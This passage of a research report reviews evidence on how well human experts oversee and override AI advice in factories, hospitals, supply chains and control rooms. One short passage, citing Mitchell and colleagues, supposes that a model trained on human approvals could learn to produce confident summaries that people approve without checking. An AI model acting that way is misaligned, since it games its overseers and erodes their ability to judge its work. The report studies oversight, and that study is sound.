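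ChatGPT-4 explained the results and answered follow-up questions. Three modelers and one breadmaking expert gave feedback. They found its answers too long, and one wrote, "I kind of can't be bothered to read so many words." ChatGPT-4 explained statistical tests correctly but was weak on breadmaking, and its answers varied with details such as whether the measurements had English or French names. Two participants found it useful as a record of the tests they had run. Newer language models would probably answer breadmaking questions better, but designers will still have to keep the answers short.

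#### A chatbot for maintenance

The German partners in the EXPLAIN project first planned to support maintenance planning in rolling mills by analyzing free-text maintenance records for recurring patterns. They turned to a chatbot after users said in interviews that interactive help with finding information would be much more useful. ChatGPT, which appeared after the project began, had also changed what people expected.

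In 2024 the partners therefore built a chatbot that searches documents for relevant passages and has a language model write an answer from them. They used ABB's public product information instead of the mill's own records because they were unsure whether they could legally use confidential data. With only this information, the chatbot can find the manufacturer's instructions for a motor, but not what happened the last time that motor overheated, which may be what a technician most wants to know. Service technicians tried the prototype, which included explanation and feedback functions. The partners report that it has high potential but give no figures.

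For answers of this kind, which involve no prediction to explain, the technician has to check that the retrieved passage supports the answer and that the passage applies to the machine in question. Showing the passage next to the answer would make the first check easy.

### More conversation and more overreliance

Unlike these studies, *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) measured whether conversation helps people decide when to reject bad advice. Its 306 participants each judged ten loan applications. They first decided alone, then saw a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70 percent of the time, and could change their decision.

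One group saw only the recommendation. A second could also explore five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, and a third got the same explanations from a chatbot with fixed menus. A fourth used a version of this chatbot that also prompted them to compare the AI's reasons with the three reasons they had given for their own first decision. The fifth group could type any question to a chatbot based on GPT-4, which ran the explanation methods and put the results into words.

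He and colleagues counted two kinds of good decision. One is switching to the AI's answer when it is right and one's own is wrong. The other is keeping one's own answer when it is right and the AI's is wrong:

| Explanations | Switched when the AI was right | Kept own answer when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy | Average session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 min |
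| Menu chatbot | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 min |
| Menu chatbot with prompts | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 min |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 min |

Every group with explanations abandoned correct answers more often than the group without them. GPT-4 chatbot users did so most often, and significantly more often than dashboard users. Final accuracy did not differ significantly, because better decisions in some cases made up for worse ones in others. In a plant, these gains and losses might not cancel out, since the harm from one wrongly accepted recommendation can outweigh the benefit of several good ones.

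The prompts did not solve the problem either, and neither did having every group commit to a decision first. He et al. suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people who have explored an explanation believe they understand the system better than they do. The tests did not support the abstract's claim that conversation improved understanding, and the GPT-4 group did worse than the other groups on the objective measure.

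Applying this result to operators requires some caution. He and colleagues chose loans because most laypeople are familiar with them, and process experts may hold on to a well-founded judgment more firmly than laypeople would. Each participant also saw only three wrong recommendations, and the researchers added the GPT-4 group after registering their plan for the study. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an expert who has questioned a system at length is better able to overrule it.

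Sessions with the GPT-4 chatbot took almost twice as long as sessions with the dashboard, which is a problem in itself because an operator facing several alarms would not have the extra time.

### Faithful answers and persuasive answers

Many researchers object that a fluent answer can persuade people without reflecting how the model works. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by about 50 researchers (Afroogh, Ahmed et al., 2026), argues that the problem lies in explaining opaque models after the fact. Such explanations often come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, the researchers argue, the original would no longer be opaque or need explaining. They conclude that either the explanation is unfaithful or nobody knows how faithful it is. They want qualified experts to test predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes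 instead.

This argument does not apply equally to everything a dialogue system might answer:

| What the expert asks | How the software answers | How the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| What would the forecast be at a lower temperature? | It runs the model again | The altered case may be impossible in the plant |
| Which inputs mattered most? | It estimates this with an explanation method | The method may rank the inputs wrongly |
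| Why does this input matter in the process? | It retrieves or writes background information | The model may use the input differently |

The first row involves no second model, so if the software runs the model correctly, the answer is exactly what the model would predict. The objection is stronger in the second row, although tests like TalkToModel's can at least compare candidate explanations. It is strongest in the third, where an answer can be true of the process but unrelated to the model. A well-designed system would tell the expert which kind of answer it is giving. Engineers can also avoid the dilemma by using a model whose workings are visible, such as a GAM. Afroogh and colleagues do not direct their criticism at such models.

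However, answers computed from the model do not prevent overreliance. The chatbot that most often led people to abandon correct answers also ran explanation methods on the model. A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction shows which inputs led to it, and an expert can easily mistake this for evidence that the prediction is right. For example, if a faulty sensor reads 20 degrees too high, the software can accurately report that the forecast depends on that reading.

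Testing predictions against outcomes avoids this confusion, but it is often too slow for the decision at hand, as with Kappa. Past outcomes are already available, however, and a dialogue system can report them. One of TalkToModel's operations looks for groups of cases in which the model is often wrong. In the published example, it found that the model had misclassified 62 percent of a group of 53 people over 30. Another group contained only two people, so the answer has to include the number of cases, as it does in TalkToModel.

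Afroogh and colleagues cite Hoffman, who reviewed 34 explanation systems and found that interactive adaptation is the approach that most helps people make sense of an AI system, but also the least used.

### How to measure shared understanding

Satisfaction is a poor measure of an explanation because people can be pleased with one that misleads them. Factual questions like those in the TalkToModel study are better, but an expert can answer them by looking up, for example, the most important input, without knowing when the model will fail.

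He and colleagues' objective measure has a different weakness. They asked participants which three inputs had most influenced their own decision, and compared these with the inputs that an explanation method ranked as most important to the model. A high score shows that a person and the model agree on which inputs matter, so an expert who understands that the model relies on the wrong inputs, and ignores them, would get a low score.

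Asking experts to predict the model's errors would avoid this. Suppose a process engineer sees the data behind 40 past forecasts, 10 of which were badly wrong, and has to say which ones not to trust. Overall accuracy is misleading here, because someone who trusts every forecast will be right 75 percent of the time. The test should count separately how many bad forecasts and how many good ones the engineer flags:

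| When tested | Bad forecasts flagged | Good forecasts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before using the dialogue system | 3 of 10 | 6 of 30 |
| Afterward, if the engineer has learned where the model fails | 7 of 10 | 6 of 30 |
| Afterward, if the engineer has only become more suspicious | 7 of 10 | 21 of 30 |

In the last row, the engineer flags 70 percent of both kinds and cannot tell them apart. The test should use forecasts that did not come up in the conversation, and a second group should use an ordinary dashboard for the same length of time. The test would also avoid the difficulty that Brorsson and colleagues had at the mine and the mill, where an operator could predict an accurate forecast just by knowing the process.

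A test of shared understanding also has to cover the software, which engineers can check by running it before and after a conversation. In the heat exchanger example, they would check whether the expected valve opening changes after the operator reports low steam pressure. They would then check that it returns to normal when the pressure does, because one morning's low pressure should not affect every later alarm.

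TalkToModel would fail the first check because none of its operations changes the model. It keeps track of what the user is asking about, and an expert can learn from it, but the expert cannot add their own knowledge. In the breadmaking prototype, a new arrow does change later estimates, but for every loaf, not just today's dough. A plant needs software that separates temporary facts, which should take effect immediately, from lasting corrections, which should go to the people who review changes to the model.

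## Do experts override the right recommendations? Evidence from factories, hospitals and supply chains

However well experts understand a system, their control only improves decisions if they reject its wrong recommendations and keep the right ones. The number of overrides does not show whether they do, because each recommendation can end in one of four ways:

| | Expert follows | Expert overrides |
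|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Good advice used | Good advice lost (underreliance) |
| AI is wrong | Error goes through (overreliance) | Error prevented |

Suppose an AI system sorts products into good and defective, and is right in 70 of 100 cases. Inspectors at two factories each override 30 of its 100 results:

| | Factory A | Factory B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results overridden | 27 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
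| Right results overridden | 3 of 70 | 21 of 70 |
| All overrides | 30 | 30 |
| Correct final decisions | 94 | 58 |

Both factories have a high override rate of 30 percent, but only Factory A's inspectors correct most of the system's errors. Factory B's inspectors override right and wrong results equally often, so they would do better to leave the system alone. A low rate also doesn't show whether inspectors override the right results. If the AI makes three errors in 100 cases and inspectors override three results, they may have caught all three errors or none.

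A plant therefore needs to measure two rates separately. Let w be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that experts override, and f the share of right ones that they override. When there are only two possible answers, overriding changes accuracy by

w × c − (1 − w) × f

This gives a gain of 24 percentage points at Factory A and a loss of 12 at Factory B. The formula also shows why it is hard to improve on an accurate system. If the AI is wrong 2 percent of the time, experts who catch 90 percent of its errors still lower overall accuracy if they override more than about 1.8 percent of its right answers. If letting an error through does ten times as much harm as a false override, experts can override up to about 18 percent of right answers before they do more harm than good.

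Decisions such as setting a digester temperature have more than two possible answers, so an operator can correctly reject a recommendation and still choose something worse. In these cases, the plant also has to compare the results of the operator's choice with those the recommendation would have produced, which it often cannot observe.

Judging overrides by their outcome can also be unfair. In the doctoral thesis *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), Zelun Tony Zhang points out that following a highly reliable system can be sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. Researchers could instead ask whether the expert or the AI was more likely to be right before the outcome was known, but they often don't know how to measure this, so most use outcomes.

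### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

Some of the best evidence from industry comes from a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had 48 of the factory's workers inspect images of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. The workers averaged almost 14 years of experience and had 35 minutes for the task, or about ten seconds per board.

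Each worker saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and a quality score from the AI. A score below 90 suggested a defect. The researchers randomly assigned some workers to also see a heatmap, which highlighted possible faults in the image of the board being inspected. Both groups saw the same scores, so any difference in performance came from the heatmap.

The researchers ran a parallel study with 113 radiologists in the United States, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of normal cases and the share of abnormal cases that people classify correctly. An inspector who approved every circuit board would be right 86 percent of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 50 percent.

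| Participants | What they saw | Right AI results overridden | Wrong AI results overridden | Balanced accuracy | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | Score | 6.5% | 86.4% | 88.6% | 95.6% |
| Factory workers | Score and heatmap | 1.4% | 96.9% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Radiologists | Score | 27.6% | 57.7% | 79.1% | 82.2% |
| Radiologists | Score and heatmap | 17.9% | 50.8% | 83.8% | 82.2% |

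Factory workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI alone. Those who saw heatmaps did slightly better than the AI on average, and 73 percent of them beat it. Both groups took about five seconds per board.

The accuracy figures imply that the AI misjudged five of the 200 boards. A typical worker who saw only the score overrode about 13 correct results and four wrong ones, compared with about three correct results and five wrong ones for a typical worker with heatmaps. The heatmaps cut overrides by more than half and made them much more accurate. A manager who saw only the falling override rate might have concluded that the workers had become complacent.

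This is strong evidence that experts can override well, but only in a limited situation. The study measured the workers' ability to catch errors on only five boards. Defects were also more common than in normal production, as Senoner and colleagues acknowledge, and a single session cannot show whether workers would stay as careful after months of use.

#### Why heatmaps helped radiologists less

Radiologists with heatmaps were also more accurate overall, but this was because they agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Senoner and colleagues conclude that explanations made experts more likely to overrule wrong predictions, but this was true only in the factory. The difference among radiologists is small, comes from about five X-rays, and has no reported significance test, so it may be chance. Still, there is no sign that the heatmaps helped them catch the AI's errors.

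A likely reason is that the heatmap is easier to check in the factory. When it highlights part of a circuit board, the worker can compare that part with the picture of a faultless board. A radiologist deciding whether a faint shadow is a lesion has no picture of the same patient's lungs without one.

Zhang's experiments had similar results. In one, 200 people read short biographies and judged each person's profession with help from an AI. Highlighting the words the AI had relied on reduced overreliance when the decision was easy. The benefit shrank as decisions became harder, and in the hardest cases the highlights tended to increase overreliance. If people have no idea of the answer, an explanation gives them little to check the recommendation against. This is a problem in a plant, because operators most need help with unfamiliar situations.

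The radiologists' results also show why accuracy alone is a poor standard. The AI classified about 45 of the 50 X-rays correctly, while radiologists averaged about 36 without heatmaps and 39 with them. But radiologists in both groups found 90 percent of the lesions, compared with 71 percent for the AI alone, by flagging many healthy patients. As Senoner and colleagues note, missing a lesion is worse than sending a healthy patient for another scan, so some of these false overrides may have been an acceptable tradeoff for finding more lesions.

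### Physicians and an AI that stopped working

The accuracy of the Siemens workers' AI stayed the same, but in a plant, a faulty sensor or a change of raw material can make a good model unreliable, and experts are supposed to notice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether experts do notice. They call their 48 participants physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students.

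Participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been right 96 percent of the time in validation. In fact, the researchers had written its recommendations themselves, making 90 percent of them correct in the first block of ten sounds, then 60, 50 and 0 percent in the next three. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

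Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they listened. The other half had to classify the sound first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Classifying first is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think about a case instead of simply accepting advice. The researchers expected it to help participants override wrong recommendations.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so they overrode 58 percent of the errors and accepted 42 percent. This is similar to older findings on mammograms, where experienced physicians failed to overrule 33 to 48 percent of wrong advice, according to Jussupow and colleagues in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020).

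After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed. Trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, although the AI was always wrong by then.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight. The expert and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the expert alone. Participants missed the first standard while the AI was working well, scoring 81 percent to the AI's 90. They missed the second after the AI began to fail, because they did worse with its advice than participants did before seeing it.

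#### Why thinking first did not help

Cognitive forcing did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, participants who classified the sound before seeing the recommendation were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the recommendation first. The effect of the order changed significantly across the four blocks, but results varied so much between participants that the gap in the last block, taken alone, could be chance, so it is safer not to conclude that forcing did harm.

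As the AI got worse, the participants who answered first became less confident in their first answers, although those answers did not become significantly less accurate. They apparently took each disagreement as a reason to doubt themselves more than the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96 percent may have contributed. A plant could reduce this risk by showing operators the system's accuracy over the past week instead of its accuracy when the company approved it.

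Cognitive forcing has done better in other experiments. Zhang's review of the research finds that it can reduce overreliance, but that people dislike it. But the loan experiment by He and colleagues also had everyone decide first, and people given explanations still abandoned many correct answers. An initial judgment seems to protect against overreliance only if people have good reason to stand by it when the AI disagrees.

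The heart-sound result may not apply directly to a control room. Almost half of the participants had no professional experience, and they heard isolated sounds without a patient or a medical history. An operator can usually check a forecast against other sensors and, eventually, a laboratory result. The decline always came in the same order, and the last block combined wrong advice with mismatched pictures, so the researchers cannot separate the two effects. Few systems fail so completely, but a more gradual failure could be even harder to notice, and real experts also deal with fatigue and competing tasks.

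### When planners know more than the forecast

Inspectors and physicians in these experiments had the same images or sounds as the AI, but experts at work often have information that the AI lacks. Supply chains provide unusually good evidence about this because companies record both the original forecast and the planner's change, and later learn how much they sold.

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. At each company, software forecast demand for individual products, and planners could adjust the forecasts. Adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the companies. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it.

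An earlier working paper by the same researchers, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives a more detailed breakdown. Three of the companies were manufacturers that forecast demand every month, and the fourth was a retailer that did so every week:

| Company | Planner's change | Median error before | Median error after | Changes in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Raised forecast | 20.2% | 17.6% | 34% |
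| Manufacturers | Lowered forecast | 20.7% | 15.7% | 28% |
| Retailer | Raised forecast | 21.2% | 43.2% | 51% |
| Retailer | Lowered forecast | 25.0% | 20.9% | 21% |

When the retailer's planners raised a forecast, they were wrong about the direction half the time and doubled the median error. For the manufacturers, raising forecasts reduced the median error but increased the average error from 29 to 40 percent, because some adjustments were very bad.

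An adjustment in the right direction can still make a forecast worse if it is too large. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 1,000 units, and a planner who expects a promotion to do well raises this to 1,300. If the company sells 1,100, the planner was right to expect an increase but has doubled the error from 100 units to 200. About a third of the manufacturers' upward adjustments went in the right direction but too far. Fildes and colleagues attribute this to optimism, since planners tended to expect too much of good news and to lower forecasts too little after bad news.

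#### Why small changes did more harm

The researchers think planners make large changes when they have reliable information, such as a confirmed promotion, and small ones when they are less sure. Consistent with this, when the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast by more than the typical amount, they were right about the direction 74 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for smaller increases.

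Many small changes may reflect no new information. Fildes and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people adjusted forecasts without knowing anything extra, apparently because they saw patterns in random variation. In one experiment, people kept adjusting even when the screen showed that their changes were making the forecasts worse and costing them money.

Small changes often made these forecasts worse, while large ones helped most. Limiting experts to small changes is therefore less attractive, even though such limits made people more willing to use a model in experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. A plant might do better to allow large changes and ask the operator to name the event behind them, although neither version of the forecasting study reports a test of this.

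Frequent adjustments can also indicate a poor model. At the retailer, repeating the previous week's sales gave a more accurate forecast than either the software or the planners. Fildes and colleagues suggest that planners may have been reacting to the software's weaknesses as well as to news about the market. In that case, the company should replace the model instead of training its planners to correct it better.

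#### Merchants and car parts

According to Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha, private information is also why most firms let managers override their software. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), they tested whether such overrides pay off at a car parts retailer. Overall, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability, by 5.77 percent in the published version.

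Merchants did better than the software for newer products whose sales were still growing, but worse for mature or declining ones. A plausible reason is that the software has little sales history for a new part, while a merchant may know which cars use it and when they will need repairs. Once there is enough sales history, the merchant's knowledge adds less, but the merchant can still misjudge.

A plant could make similar distinctions. Operators are likely to know more than the model during a start-up, after maintenance or when a new raw material arrives. During long periods of stable production, they may only be reacting to noise. But a sensor can fail during stable production too, so these distinctions are better for deciding when to ask for a reason than when to forbid an override. Engineers could also learn from the recorded reasons which facts the model needs as inputs.

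### What the average experiment shows

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and there were signs of gains in tasks that involved creating something.

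When people alone were better than the AI, combining the two tended to improve results further, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make them worse. People who are better at a task are probably also better at telling when the AI has made a mistake. Merchants likewise added value where they knew more than the software and reduced it elsewhere.

The meta-analysis covers experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023, many of which used laypeople and simple tasks, so it does not establish that a plant's operators will do harm. But it does mean that a company cannot assume an expert and an accurate AI will do better together than the AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a more recent review, describes the same problem in medicine, where physicians often dismiss correct suggestions because they prefer their own first impression, and accept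 incorrect ones that fit it. Critics of human review argue that if the AI is consistently better at a task, a reviewer mainly adds noise.

That argument is strongest for routine cases that resemble the AI's training data. An average over many ordinary cases provides little evidence about rare failures, which are a major reason to have an expert. If an operator slightly worsens 1,000 ordinary decisions but prevents one explosion, the average will look bad even though the plant is better off. But experiments rarely include enough such failures to show how often operators would prevent them.

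### The case against relying on individual oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Requiring oversight can then do harm, because it makes a flawed algorithm seem safe and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the person who reviews its output. Green proposed that agencies first be required to show evidence that the planned oversight works.

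Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, likewise warn hospitals against depending on physicians to stay watchful. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their paper is about AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human involvement. Users have to approve one request after another, so they get tired and stop reading closely. They also get less practice at the task itself, which makes them less able to recognize a mistake.

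Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight can affect how the model is trained. If developers treat approvals as evidence of good work and train on them, the system may learn to produce confident summaries that people approve quickly. The same could happen in a plant that retrains its models on operators' responses, because an operator who accepts a forecast without checking it produces the same label as one who accepts it after checking.

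The argument applies less directly to a system that gives a few pieces of advice per shift. Mitchell and colleagues contrast agents with search engines, whose results people can evaluate one at a time, and a Kappa forecast is more like a search result in this respect. Some of the evidence they cite is also preliminary, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

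#### Measured loss of skill

Colonoscopy provides more direct evidence. In this procedure, a physician examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four centers in Poland that had introduced an AI to help find them. In examinations done without the AI, physicians found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the centers introduced it and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterward.

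The drop is what one would expect from Bainbridge's argument, and the physicians were experienced. But the study was not randomized, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. It also measured performance without the AI, so it does not show that patients did worse when the AI was on. Unaided performance still matters in a plant, because the expert has to take over when the system fails.

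Overreliance can also grow without any loss of skill. Zhang had 47 people make 50 decisions each with an AI's help, either in one sitting or in ten short sessions at least an hour apart. In both groups, people agreed with the AI more as they went on, spent less time on each decision and accepted more of its errors. The breaks did not prevent this, so tiredness alone does not explain it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks among other remedies, but this experiment suggests breaks won't be enough if people are getting used to the system and paying less attention.

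### Supporting the expert's own reasoning

Zhang argues that part of the problem is what designers ask experts to do. When a system presents a finished recommendation, the expert has to reason backward to check an answer they had no part in producing. Zhang proposes that AI instead support the steps that lead to a decision, such as gathering information and spotting constraints, and make a recommendation only toward the end, if at all.

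*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. In one scenario, the destination airport closed and the pilots had to choose another. Hanover looked best by the AI's criteria, but heavy traffic, which the system did not consider, made it a poor choice. The researchers wanted to know whether pilots would think of the traffic themselves.

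Every pilot had a table of nearby airports with information such as weather and flight time. Depending on the group, the system added nothing else, recommended airports once the emergency began, highlighted possible problems throughout the flight, or did both:

| What the system added to the table | Pilots who chose Hanover |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 |
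| Hints and recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Pilots who received recommendations without hints were the only group to do significantly worse than the group without AI. The two of them who thought of the traffic had both set the recommendations aside at first and considered the options themselves. The recommendations also did not save time compared with the hints, because pilots had to review them.

The experiment had only eight pilots in each group, so it cannot show that hints are safer than recommendations. Half of the pilots with hints alone also chose Hanover, and a red highlight marking a slightly wet runway put some off a better airport, even though they knew the runway was fine. The result does show that experienced professionals can overlook something obvious when a system offers them an answer that does not account for it. The pilots most valued the table itself, which 30 of the 32 praised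 for bringing information together quickly.

Cognitive forcing gave the physicians no extra help with their first answer, whereas this approach let the pilots use hints to learn about nearby airports before anything went wrong. A pulp mill could similarly show operators, early in the shift, which readings have changed and which past episodes look comparable, then recommend a temperature later, once they have formed their own view. This would take more of their attention on quiet shifts, and there may be no time for it during a fast upset.

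### Practice, planted errors and audits

Experts need practice even when the system is well designed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that they regularly do the task without AI and learn what kinds of errors to expect from it. They also suggest planting known errors in the AI's output to see whether people catch them. These tests give a reliable count of missed errors, which ordinary operation rarely does. An operator who sees three recommendations per shift from a system that is wrong 1 percent of the time will encounter an error only about once in 33 shifts.

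To test operators with planted errors, a plant would have to use a simulator or make sure that the errors could never reach the process. It would also need many planted errors, because if an operator catches 15 of 20, the true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 51 to 91 percent. Results for a whole team are more informative than those for one person and less likely to be used to rank employees. Mitchell and colleagues recognize that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start to work toward the measure instead of good oversight.

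Some AI failures are hard for a single user to detect. Each physician in the heart-sound experiment heard ten sounds per block, too few to estimate the AI's accuracy. Hospitals and manufacturers that collect results from many users could notice a decline in accuracy much sooner, so Schlicker and colleagues want them to share responsibility for detecting malfunctions. Physicians would still contribute by reporting results that seem wrong.

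Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, would rely even less on individual physicians. Price wants regulators to require tests of how medical AI performs with minimal clinician oversight, and wants experts to check random samples once it is in use, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). This would make care available in places with few specialists. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price also called for monitoring how well the human and the AI perform together over time.

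Random checks can reveal a rising error rate, but they cannot stop a particular error before it damages a digester. They also change the expert's role from deciding each case to supervising a system that decides. A plant that wants its operators to keep the final decision can use the same checks to find out how good their overrides are. Each month, an engineer could review a random sample of accepted and rejected recommendations, without knowing at first which were which, and sort them into the four outcomes. Reviewing only the rejected ones would miss the wrong recommendations that operators accepted.

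## Control rooms: how override works in air traffic control and power grids

A monthly audit of overrides is meaningful only if operators had a real chance to override. In a control room, that chance depends on how the software lets operators disagree and how long each way takes. Researchers have studied this in detail with air traffic controllers, and operators of high-voltage power grids have begun to use AI advice in working control rooms.

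### More than accept or reject

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes how people can change what an AI system does without shutting it down. An intervention lasts for a set time or only for the current case, and then the automation resumes. An emergency stop ends the process and may require an awkward restart, while a reconfiguration, such as modifying the model, changes the system permanently.

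Some truck drivers switch off their automatic braking because it reacts to cars merging in front of them, then forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the function for a preset time and signals when it is back on. Plant operators who turn off model-predictive control could also forget to turn it back on, and the next shift might not know that it is off.

An override can take at least six forms:

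| Form | Example | What it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | A controller declines an advised turn | Time to find another solution |
| Adjust | The controller turns the aircraft 20 degrees instead of 15 | Knowledge of what the advice is trying to achieve |
| Substitute | The controller turns the other aircraft instead | An independent picture of the traffic |
| Pause | A grid operator suspends automatic switching while a crew works on a line | A safe state to hold, and a clear signal before automation resumes |
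| Reverse | The operator closes a switch that the software opened | An action that can be undone, and a record of the earlier state |
| Return to manual control | The operator takes over all switching | Enough practiced staff who know the current state |

Herrmann ranks interventions in six levels of mental effort. The easiest is pausing the system or rejecting its output. The second is taking over by hand or changing a single decision, and the third is temporarily changing the data, thresholds or rules behind it. The three hardest are experimenting with such changes, setting them for a future period or type of case, and managing their side effects on other processes.

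If an AI system advises replacing a pump because its pressure fluctuates, the operator can reject the warning or raise the threshold for that pump. With more effort, the operator can check whether the new threshold would have suppressed past warnings that proved correct. Raising the threshold for a month is harder to classify as either a one-time override or a permanent change, because it affects future cases but eventually expires. A company with change control would have to decide in advance whether operators may make such temporary changes without approval.

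The levels come from a theory of how people plan their actions, and Herrmann has not tested them in experiments. Herrmann also suggests that a system could by itself end an intervention that might lead to danger. This could prevent an accident, but it would give the software, rather than the expert, final decision authority in the cases where they disagree most.

### What an override needs

The time an operator has to decide depends on the available alternatives as well as the deadline. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), a perspective article in *iScience*, uses the term *last time to decide* for the deadline minus the time an action takes to work. Suppose an overloaded power line will disconnect at 14:30. Reducing a power plant's output takes 20 minutes, so the last time to decide on it is 14:10. Switching takes five minutes,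 so the last time to decide on it is 14:25. An operator who rejects a switching proposal at 14:15 still has ten minutes to decide on a switching action, but can no longer reduce the plant's output in time.

Recommendations also have to arrive slowly enough for an operator to review them. If a system makes 30 an hour and each takes three minutes to review, an operator who does nothing else can review only 20, so the backlog grows by ten an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 80 recommendations are waiting, which would take another four hours to review. Those 80 actions have not happened if the system needs approval, but they have gone ahead without review if the operator only has a veto.

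Reviewing each recommendation in two minutes would take the whole hour and leave no time to watch the process or work out an alternative. If review should take up no more than half of an operator's time, and each recommendation takes three minutes to review, the system can make at most ten an hour. The company could also add staff, group related recommendations or let the software handle routine cases alone. If the software handles routine cases alone, the company should acknowledge that operators no longer decide them.

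Operators also need to know what the system has not checked and what will happen if they do nothing. Mussi and colleagues call for clear warnings when the AI is uncertain or fails, and for a way to return to manual control. But manual control is a safe fallback only if people can handle the workload. If a control room uses AI to manage more traffic with the same staff, they may be unable to manage all of it by hand.

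Finally, some protection should work regardless of what the AI or the operator decides. Mussi and colleagues explain that railway signaling is independent of the system that reschedules trains, so a bad rescheduling decision can cause delays but not danger. Aircraft carry collision avoidance equipment that does not rely on ground controllers. Overloaded power lines disconnect automatically, but this protection is less complete because the electricity moves to neighboring lines and may overload them too.

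### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, usually by at least five nautical miles at cruising altitude. When two aircraft are on course to come closer than that, the controller can turn either one or change its speed or altitude. Several solutions are usually safe, so controllers develop their own styles. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) uses the term *strategic conformance* for how closely an automated system's way of solving problems matches an individual person's.

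Their earlier experiment, part of a European project called MUFASA, tested whether controllers would accept advice that matched their own style perfectly. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland first solved simulated conflicts by hand. About two weeks later, they worked through the same traffic with what they believed was an automated adviser. In half of the cases, the advice was the controller's own earlier solution, and in the other half it was a colleague's different but workable one. The researchers rotated the map and renamed the waypoints, and controllers later said they had not recognized their own solutions.

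Controllers accepted 75 percent of their own solutions and 57 percent of their colleagues'. They also responded faster to their own, averaging 4.9 seconds compared with 5.9. Even so, they rejected 61 of 256 replays of their own solutions, or 23.8 percent, according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*.

Traffic had as large an effect as style. Controllers accepted 75 percent of the advice in heavy traffic and 57 percent in light traffic. The researchers suspect that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice. If so, people are most likely to accept bad advice when they are busiest.

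In some runs the advice took effect only if the controller approved it within 15 seconds, and in others it took effect unless the controller vetoed it. The researchers found no difference between the two, probably because these controllers rarely let the time run out.

At five seconds per response, the 30 recommendations in the workload example take two and a half minutes. But five seconds may be enough only to recognize a familiar solution in a simple simulation, where aircraft stayed at one altitude and there was no wind. The experiment also does not show whether controllers overrode the right advice, because all the advice was workable.

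#### Why they disagreed with themselves

The 2015 study looked for explanations with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. One possible explanation was that controllers are inconsistent, so each controller solved the same conflict four times, mixed in with other conflicts to hide the repetition. Ten were consistent all four times by at least one measure, such as always turning an aircraft to the right. But only six always dealt with the same aircraft, and only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. A replay of one earlier solution may therefore differ from what the controller would do today.

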